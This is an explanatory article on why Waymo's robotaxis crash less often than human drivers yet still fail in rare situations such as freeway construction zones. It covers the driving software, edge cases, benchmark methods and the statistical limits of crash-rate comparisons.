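# Edge-case failures of autonomous vehicles: why cars that crash less than human drivers still fail where people rarely do

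## What an autonomous vehicle does and what counts as an edge case

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven entirely by on-board computers, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. By Waymo's own count, its vehicles had about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile through June 2026 than human drivers in the same areas. But in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, barred Waymo's vehicles from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

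A fleet can have a good overall record and still behave dangerously in one kind of place. The crash figure is an average over many miles, and its human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition that makes severe injury substantially likely unless somebody restricts operations before an investigation can finish. The definition concerns future risk, so nobody has to have been hurt already, and Waymo says that its recent construction-zone encounters on U.S. Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It is easier to see how a fleet with a good record can fail in such places after looking at what the vehicle does at an ordinary junction.

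### One left turn

A robotaxi is waiting to turn left at a green light with no arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority. A car is approaching with a cyclist some way behind it, and a pedestrian stands beside the crosswalk that the robotaxi must cross at the end of its turn. The hardware and software that handle this situation make up the automated driving system, or ADS.

Long before the trip, Waymo maps each new area in detail, including lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks. The vehicle's computer matches live sensor readings against that map to work out where the vehicle is, since GPS can drop out. The map already shows the shape of the turn at this junction and where the crosswalk is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", a starting expectation that the system weighs together with what the sensors detect.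 Using the map this way leaves more computing power for whatever is new on the street, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

The sensors come in three kinds. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of everything nearby by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Cameras capture colour and text, so the vehicle uses them to detect that a traffic light is green. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. The sensors overlap by design. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have cleaning systems for the cameras and rely on lidar and radar where a camera's view is poor (Waymo, 2026).

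Perception turns these readings into a description of the scene, which here would include a car at a certain distance and speed, a bicycle behind it, a pedestrian standing still, and a green light. Prediction then forecasts how each road user may move, usually as several possible paths. The oncoming car will probably go straight, though it might slow down, and the pedestrian might step out. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. In this case the vehicle would creep forward, let the car and the cyclist pass, turn, and stop short of the crosswalk if the pedestrian has started to cross. Control converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. The system repeats this cycle throughout the turn, so a new plan replaces the old one if the cyclist speeds up.

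A mistake in perception can cause mistakes in prediction and planning. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction has no cyclist to forecast, and the planner may pick a gap that does not exist. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards like this, where nothing in the vehicle is broken. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, use it to trace how an unfamiliar sign might lead to a hazard. In their example, a road sign that requires drivers to stop has a design that was not in the perception software's training data. The software mislabels the sign, and the vehicle may drive on. If the wrong label is that of another sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle stops anyway, so only the first kind of mistake could show up in a crash record.

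Waymo's vehicles also have a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, backup steering and braking, and independent collision-avoidance systems. Most of these protect against parts that break. Collision avoidance may stop a car from hitting a barrier, but backup brakes don't help if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

### What engineers write and what the software learns

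In early self-driving systems, programmers wrote much of this by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of programmers deciding that the software's record of another vehicle should hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Separate modules found pedestrians, tracked cars and read traffic lights. Waymo says the industry's collection of modules became impossible to maintain at scale.

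Today neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from training examples, handle most of the left turn, so nobody has to specify how big a gap in traffic is big enough. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large parts. A "sensor fusion encoder", built for speed, combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, interprets the scene as a whole. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to forecast what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the vehicle. Engineers train the parts together, so when the decoder's output differs from the driving in a training example, the correction passes back through the other two. Waymo also trains the system in simulation, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad.

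People still write limits on what the vehicle may do. A separate on-board layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks each proposed trajectory against the laws of physics and the traffic code. Yet Waymo also describes this layer as "AI-based" and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty. So even the part of the system one would most expect to be a plain list of rules appears to be partly learned.

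Other companies rely more on learning. Wayve, a British developer, trains a single network for the whole driving task. Tesla dropped its older modular code because, its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy said, "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI suggests that the contrast with Waymo may be partly marketing, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. The suggestion seems fair. All of these systems can struggle with unusual situations, because learned components tend to do well only on what their training examples cover, and written rules work only where somebody foresaw the need for them.

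### Who is watching, and where the system may drive

Many cars on sale can steer and keep their distance without being autonomous in the sense used here. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms regulators borrow, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Level 2 as driver assistance in which the car controls both speed and steering but a person must stay fully engaged the whole time. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task within set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, so nobody on board has to be ready to take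 over.

The distinction between driver assistance and full autonomy matters in rare situations. When a driver-assistance system mishandles an unusual situation, an attentive driver corrects it, often before anyone could call it a failure, so the safety record reflects both the car and the driver. Waymo argues from this that only fully driverless miles show what a system can do, since people "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations. Waymo has an interest in saying so because it has far more driverless miles than its rivals, but the reasoning is sound.

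The set conditions, which include the roads, weather, speeds and times of day the system was designed for, are called its operational design domain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must state this domain in its application and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. Some domains are narrow. In one version of the California DMV's list of permit holders, WeRide could test in San Jose and Santa Clara by day, at up to 50 mph, in weather no worse than light rain. Zoox could test at any hour, but only in Foster City and part of San Francisco, at up to 40 and 45 mph.

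Such a domain keeps a vehicle out of places and weather that it cannot handle. It does much less to limit what the vehicle may encounter inside the boundary. A permit that covers a freeway, for example, also covers the night when a road crew closes two of its lanes. Abrecht and colleagues list what a full description of a single intersection would have to include, from the layout, signs, signals and every road user to the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. The combinations are practically endless, so the domain can only be a coarse description.

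### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Engineers call such situations edge cases, but the field has no unified definition of the term and no numerical threshold for "rare", according to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding them. The survey starts from a definition by Koopman and colleagues, in which an edge case is a situation that occurs only occasionally but still needs specific design attention if the vehicle is to handle it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative here, and describes situations that occur often enough to cause problems for a full-scale fleet but are missing from the design or its requirements.

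Vater and colleagues also treat novelty as a mark of an edge case. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on city streets, but they soon stopped being rare. The researchers define an edge case as one in which a single condition is extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility. They use "corner case" for a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car that brakes suddenly. Few people keep to this distinction. Rahmani and colleagues give the combination of high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn as an example of an edge case, though it looks more like a corner case by Vater's scheme. Their survey covers both because the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

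An anomaly is data that differs greatly from what the system expects, whether or not it matters for driving. A strange object in a field far from the road is an anomaly but poses no difficulty. The rain, the bend and the braking car may contain no anomalous data.

For reading incident reports, it is enough to define an edge case more loosely, as a rare driving situation that the system handles badly or that its designers did not plan for. Whether a situation qualifies depends on the system, so the same scene may be an edge case for one company's software and routine for another's. A software update can also make an edge case routine, or the reverse.

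Together, these situations are called the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a vehicle fleet meets some of them often. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand kinds of odd situation and each occurs once in ten million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait about 800 years, on average, to meet a particular kind, but would meet one of the thousand roughly every ten months. A fleet would meet about a hundred odd situations per million miles, and Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. Most of those hundred would be of different kinds, so fixing one kind would barely change the total.

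### Rare in the data, easy for a person

A situation can be rare without being difficult for a person. A particular arrangement of cones, signs and trucks across a freeway at night can be scarce in the data from which a self-driving system learns, while almost any licensed driver understands it at a glance. Someone who passes roadworks every week may therefore reasonably object to calling a coned-off lane an edge case. In May 2026, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with a passenger, Elliot Slade, on board. "There were construction signs," he told CBS News. "There were lights going on." He could see police in the distance, and the car sped up.

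Conversely, a situation that is hard for people may not be an edge case for an ADS. A child running out from behind a parked van is a hard case for any human driver, who may be looking elsewhere and needs time to react. An ADS monitors every side of the vehicle at once, and a pedestrian is not an unusual object for it to detect.

People mostly crash because they look at a phone, drive after drinking or sleeping too little, or go too fast for the road. In nearly all of these cases, the driver knew how to handle the road but failed to do it. Software that pays constant attention and keeps to the speed limit removes a large share of such lapses. Waymo accurately describes this advantage when it advertises a system that "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted".

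Sober, attentive drivers use knowledge from outside driving to understand an unfamiliar scene. They know that cones and bright vests mean people are working on foot nearby, that a police officer's raised hand overrules a green light, and that brown water hiding the road surface may be deep, even if they have never driven into a flood. Electric scooters gave them little trouble when new, since anyone could see a person moving fast on small wheels. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector whose training data contained no scooters would generally label the rider a pedestrian. A forecast of the rider's movement based on walking pace would then be wrong.

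Waymo is trying to supply some of this knowledge with a vision-language model built with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire, but the lanes beside it may be clear. A system that checks only for free space would drive past, whereas the vision-language model can signal that another route would be better. The model can also help with a police officer's hand signals at a crash. But Waymo acknowledges that models of this type are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging where things are in space, so in its vehicles the model only provides hints to the faster parts that do the driving.

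## The evidence that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers

Waymo publishes a running count of its crashes and miles, and compares them with the record of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, its vehicles had covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles in these places. The term means that there was no human driver in the car, though often there was no rider either. Waymo gives the results in incidents per million miles:

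| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about 1,023. Waymo's rate was 0.67, which comes to about 182 crashes, or 841 fewer. The count includes every crash in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who caused it. With 182 crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

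The serious-injury figure is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo's rates and percentages imply about 58 expected crashes and only three observed, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. For a count of three, the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the 58 expected, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. So the reduction is almost certainly large, but the 95% estimate is imprecise.

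The count of three may also rise, because Waymo puts a crash in this category only when a police report confirms a serious injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown". Waymo's figures through March 2026, which show 94% fewer such crashes over about 220.6 million miles, also imply three events. The count therefore seems not to have risen over another 50 million miles, either because no such crashes occurred or because some police reports had not arrived. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to make one meaningful.

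### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind the human figures. The method starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. Three further choices affect the result.

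Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and its rate for those is 82% lower than the human rate.

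The human benchmark also depends on where in a city the cars drive. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis drive where their customers are. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. A fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs would have a benchmark of five per million miles, even if most human driving in the county is suburban.

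Comparisons also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles and explains why with an example. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it seem twice as dangerous. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

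The robotaxi crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle stood in a legal parking space, because such vehicles are also missing from police data. This keeps the comparison even, but it also means that if a Waymo stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash won't appear in Waymo's total.

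### An independent check and the insurance record

The fullest outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. The researchers allowed for unreported human crashes by lowering Waymo's figures rather than raising the human ones. They read the written account of each Waymo crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles".

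Whether Waymo's crash rate is above or below the human rate depends on which crashes are counted. At the time, NHTSA's reporting order covered any physical contact, however slight, and the IIHS sample contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The researchers judged that people would or might have reported only 64 of the 372 Waymo crashes. Counting only those 64, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

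Judgements like these are subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, but the two rates would be equal only if about 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside were really of the kind people report. Injuries leave less room for interpretation. Waymo had 14 injury crashes among the 64, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. In another seven, the severity of any injury was unknown. Counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's rate about 72% below the human one.

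An 81% reduction is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, but the two analyses differ sharply on San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Applying the same 32% correction to the IIHS figures makes the two nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but raises the San Francisco figure only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense parts of the city where its cars drive.

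Waymo's approach better matches where its cars drive. But more than half of its 1,023 expected injury crashes come from San Francisco, so the total depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Replacing that benchmark with the corrected IIHS figure would lower the expected total to about 625, and Waymo's actual count of 182 would still be 71% below that. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how one draws the boundary around San Francisco, but it is large with either benchmark.

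Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for harm they blame on the insured vehicle. Such claims come closer than crash counts to measuring fault. Waymo reports that its vehicles had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A follow-up over about 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

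The follow-up also tested whether Waymo's cars do better simply because they are newer than most cars on the road. Compared with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. Trent Victor of Waymo is an author of both insurance studies, so they test the result on different data but not independently.

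### Which crashes the cars avoid

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, broke the reduction down into 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The largest part came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment. Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes. The researchers found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

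Waymo's figures through June 2026, with nearly five times the mileage, show the same pattern. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
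| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 avoided injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes would make up about a sixth of injury crashes at human rates, but they make up nearly half of Waymo's.

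The difference comes largely from how much control the robotaxi has over each type of crash. Many intersection crashes come from lapses that constant attention prevents, such as running a red light, and a robotaxi can sometimes brake in response to other people's mistakes. Almost all single-vehicle crashes are also within its control. But a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do very little to avoid being hit from behind by a driver who is looking at a phone.

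Teoh and colleagues separated two-vehicle rear-end crashes by whether the Waymo struck the other vehicle or was struck. Waymo's vehicles ran into the car ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below that at which human drivers are hit from behind, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

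This split may have a weakness, because the IIHS researchers worked out who hit whom from accounts written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of report and found that its classifications tended to follow the operator's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model, using only the text, classified only seven of them that way.

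Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main analysis of rear-end crashes, and the pattern remained. Among the more severe crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers the ratio is 1, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The IIHS counts of 2 and 13 give a similar ratio of 0.15.

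Jang examined how the vehicles were moving at impact and found no sign that robotaxis provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Such braking would raise the number of times they are struck and make the ratio look better than it should. The IIHS figures also suggest that Waymo vehicles are hit from behind less often than human drivers, which would be unlikely if sudden braking were a major cause. Some of these crashes may still involve an unnecessary stop.

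### Limits of the comparison, and Waymo's replies

Waymo's researchers wrote the benchmark paper and the 56.7-million-mile study. Waymo also supplies the mileage, and even IIHS had to get that figure from the company. Scanlon says in a 2026 conference paper that for some technologies, only the developers can provide the information needed to trace performance. Waymo publishes its miles by city, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the data behind the location weighting, so that anyone can redo the calculation. It adds that NHTSA can investigate missing reports. Publishing this data guards well against mistakes in the analysis, but less well against an error in the mileage, which nobody outside Waymo can readily check.

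Injury rates are harder to compare because robotaxis often drive empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, whereas 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody on board. Across all operators, Jang found that among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human-driven vehicle. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity, which is separate from any difference in how often crashes happen.

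Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everybody in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction. But empty miles still add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. At Waymo's current rates, injury crashes would increase overall only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

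The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it compares its cars with this average because it wants to measure the effect of adding them to traffic as it is. It also says that calculating a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver, but in particular traffic conflicts, not in crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe".

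The difference between average drivers and sober, attentive ones matters to someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive home sober. To match Waymo's injury rate, sober and attentive drivers would need about 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. That seems unlikely, because other people also crash into careful drivers, but the data to test it don't exist.

Neither side of the comparison includes much snow, because the five cities get so little of it. The results therefore can't show how Waymo would compare with human drivers in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo also cannot adjust for the hours when its cars are busiest, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and in the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does drive more at night than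 most people, the benchmark understates the human risk and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

Road speed, however, may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not tell how much driving on slower roads contributed to Waymo's lower crash rate.

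The human benchmark leaves out freeways, but Waymo does not clearly say whether its 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. It says it has driven only limited freeway miles and is focusing on surface streets. Its announcement of the figures refers to "over 270 million miles of fully autonomous operations", which sounds like a total for all roads.

If freeway miles are in the total, the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, because human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets. The effect is probably small. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways where human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,023 to about 948, and the reduction from 82% to 81%. The IIHS result doesn't have this problem, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years it covers.

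More seriously, none of these figures can show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways, where California's DMV intervened. Waymo says it will report freeway results separately once it has driven enough miles on them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* already provides benchmarks for human drivers on freeways in urban areas of Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. The injury-crash rate is about three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix, so a single national freeway figure would be a poor benchmark.

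### What Tesla, Zoox and Baidu disclose

No other robotaxi operator offers a record comparable to Waymo's, because US companies do not have to report their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo provides its driverless miles voluntarily but other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

Teoh and colleagues found that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would or might have reported to the police, counting those with a safety driver on board. Without the number of miles driven, Zoox's crash rate can't be compared with that of human drivers. Missing mileage also prevents a comparison for Tesla's robotaxis. Crash figures for Tesla's driver-assistance system can't be used instead, since those cars have a person at the wheel. Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis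 mainly in China, outside NHTSA's reporting order, so a fair comparison would need a benchmark from Chinese roads and complete crash and mileage data from Baidu.

Waymo's results may not hold for other fleets. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ended driverless operations in October 2023, drove in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that people would or might have told the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Among crashes in driverless operation, 29% of Cruise's were side-on collisions, compared with 17% of Waymo's. These figures show that driverless fleets can have quite different crash records, but they do not prove that Cruise was more dangerous, because they are shares of crashes rather than rates per mile and the two companies also drove in different places and years.

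Jang's method doesn't need mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types in each group. Across all operators, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller. With Waymo, the largest operator, excluded, automated vehicles still rear-ended another vehicle only 0.14 times for each time they were rear-ended, though the uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The other companies' cars therefore seem to be rear-ended more often than they rear-end others, as Waymo's are, but their crash rate per mile is still unknown.

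## How a good average can hide a bad situation

Waymo's injury-crash rate is a weighted average of its rates in all the situations its cars meet. For each situation, take the share of total miles that the cars drive in it, multiply that by the number of crashes per million miles there, and add up the results:

overall rate = (share 1 × rate 1) + (share 2 × rate 2) + (share 3 × rate 3) + …

Waymo's injury-crash figures by city can serve as an example, with each city as one "situation":

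| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

The average of the five Waymo rates, weighted by miles, is 0.67, which matches the overall figure. The overall reduction of 82% overstates the reduction in Los Angeles and understates it in San Francisco.

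Robotaxis have driven millions of miles even in Atlanta, but the kinds of place where they get into trouble account for far fewer miles than a city does. In an invented example, cars drive 100 of every million miles through some awkward kind of roadworks. Human drivers have 10 injury crashes per million miles there and the ADS has 1,000, so the ADS is a hundred times as dangerous. Yet the roadworks add only 0.1 (0.0001 × 1,000) to the ADS's overall rate. If that rate was 0.67 before, it is now 0.77, which is still about 80% below the human rate of 3.77. The ADS would match the human average only if it had an injury crash every 32 miles in the roadworks.

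Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, a problem of that size would mean about 27 extra injury crashes. This would lower the headline figure only from 82% to 80%, but somebody reading the crash reports one by one would surely notice 27 crashes in the same kind of roadworks.

Waymo, by contrast, argues that its crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is a good argument for Waymo's examples of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and another driver running a red light, because its cars meet these regularly, but it fails for anything as rare as the invented roadworks.

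Waymo's own mistakes also have little effect on the average because other drivers cause so many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported so far in 2026 happened while its car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). If Waymo's own errors caused a fifth of its injury crashes, the number of crashes they caused could double and its overall injury crash rate would still be 79% below the human rate.

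### An early attempt to compare situations

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, looked for the conditions in which automated vehicles do worse than human drivers. They matched each of 548 California crashes involving an automated vehicle with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place or a similar one nearby, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They estimated which conditions were more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). Automated vehicles did better in most other conditions, including rain, which had an odds ratio of 0.34.

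The first figure compares crashes with other crashes, because every vehicle in the data had crashed and the study does not include miles driven. It therefore can't show that automated vehicles are "five times as likely to crash at dusk", though the paper's wording encourages that reading. If, over the same distance, human drivers crashed 5 times at dusk and 95 times in other light, while automated vehicles crashed 3 times at dusk and 15 times in other light, the automated vehicles would be safer in both conditions. Yet the odds that one of their crashes happened at dusk would be 3 to 15, against 5 to 95 for people, an odds ratio of 3.8. A vehicle that avoids most ordinary crashes will tend to look bad on this measure in whatever condition it improves on least. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding also describe the number of accidents per distance travelled as crucial to the study.

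There are other reasons to be cautious about the large ratio for dawn and dusk. In the full data, which also include driver-assistance systems, only 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The large ratio appears only after matching, and because the researchers matched on time of day, there may have been few groups in which the light differed much. People were also driving many of the "automated" vehicles when they crashed, including 72% of those that ran into the back of another car. California required companies to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, while the human crashes came from police records.

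Later work suggests the opposite about turning. In Jang's comparison, turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes. The language model would have had to miss more than half of all such crashes for its sorting mistakes to explain that gap. Jang notes that the two studies address different questions and does not try to reconcile them. Waymo's record per mile is stronger evidence, since it shows far fewer injury crashes at intersections, where most turns take place. No study has properly tested the dusk result. Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight and had no mileage data by lighting condition.

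### Failures that involve no crash

A crash rate can also miss a failure completely. The number of injury crashes per million miles in any one situation is how often the vehicle meets that situation, multiplied by how often it then makes a mistake and how often the mistake injures someone. If the last number is close to zero, the vehicle can fail repeatedly without changing the crash rate.

A robotaxi makes a serious mistake if it drives past a stopped school bus while the children are still on the kerb, or enters a closed lane and leaves before reaching the workers. Waymo's crash rate includes neither mistake if there is no contact. The human benchmark leaves out near misses too, but a low injury rate is still no evidence that a fleet stops for school buses.

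If a fleet makes a certain mistake 1,000 times a year and one in 5,000 of those mistakes injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 a year, so most years will pass without any. If the fleet grows tenfold and the software stays the same, the expected number rises to two a year. Someone who waited for the crash figures would learn of the problem only after people were hurt, although the mistakes could have been counted from the start.

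### What a record of zero can show

When a fleet has had no failures of some kind, there is a simple way to work out how much that proves. Say the true rate is r failures per mile and that failures happen independently of each other. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn), which shrinks as r grows. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

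e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works equally well with encounters in place of miles.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no such crash in any of them, but that figure is strong evidence of improvement in Los Angeles and close to none in Atlanta. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without a serious-injury crash put the upper bound on Waymo's true rate at about 0.045 per million miles. The human rate is 0.15, so Waymo's is very likely at least 70% lower. In Austin, the upper bound is 0.14 against a human rate of 0.17, which is barely enough to show any improvement. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35,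 well above the human rate of 0.22.

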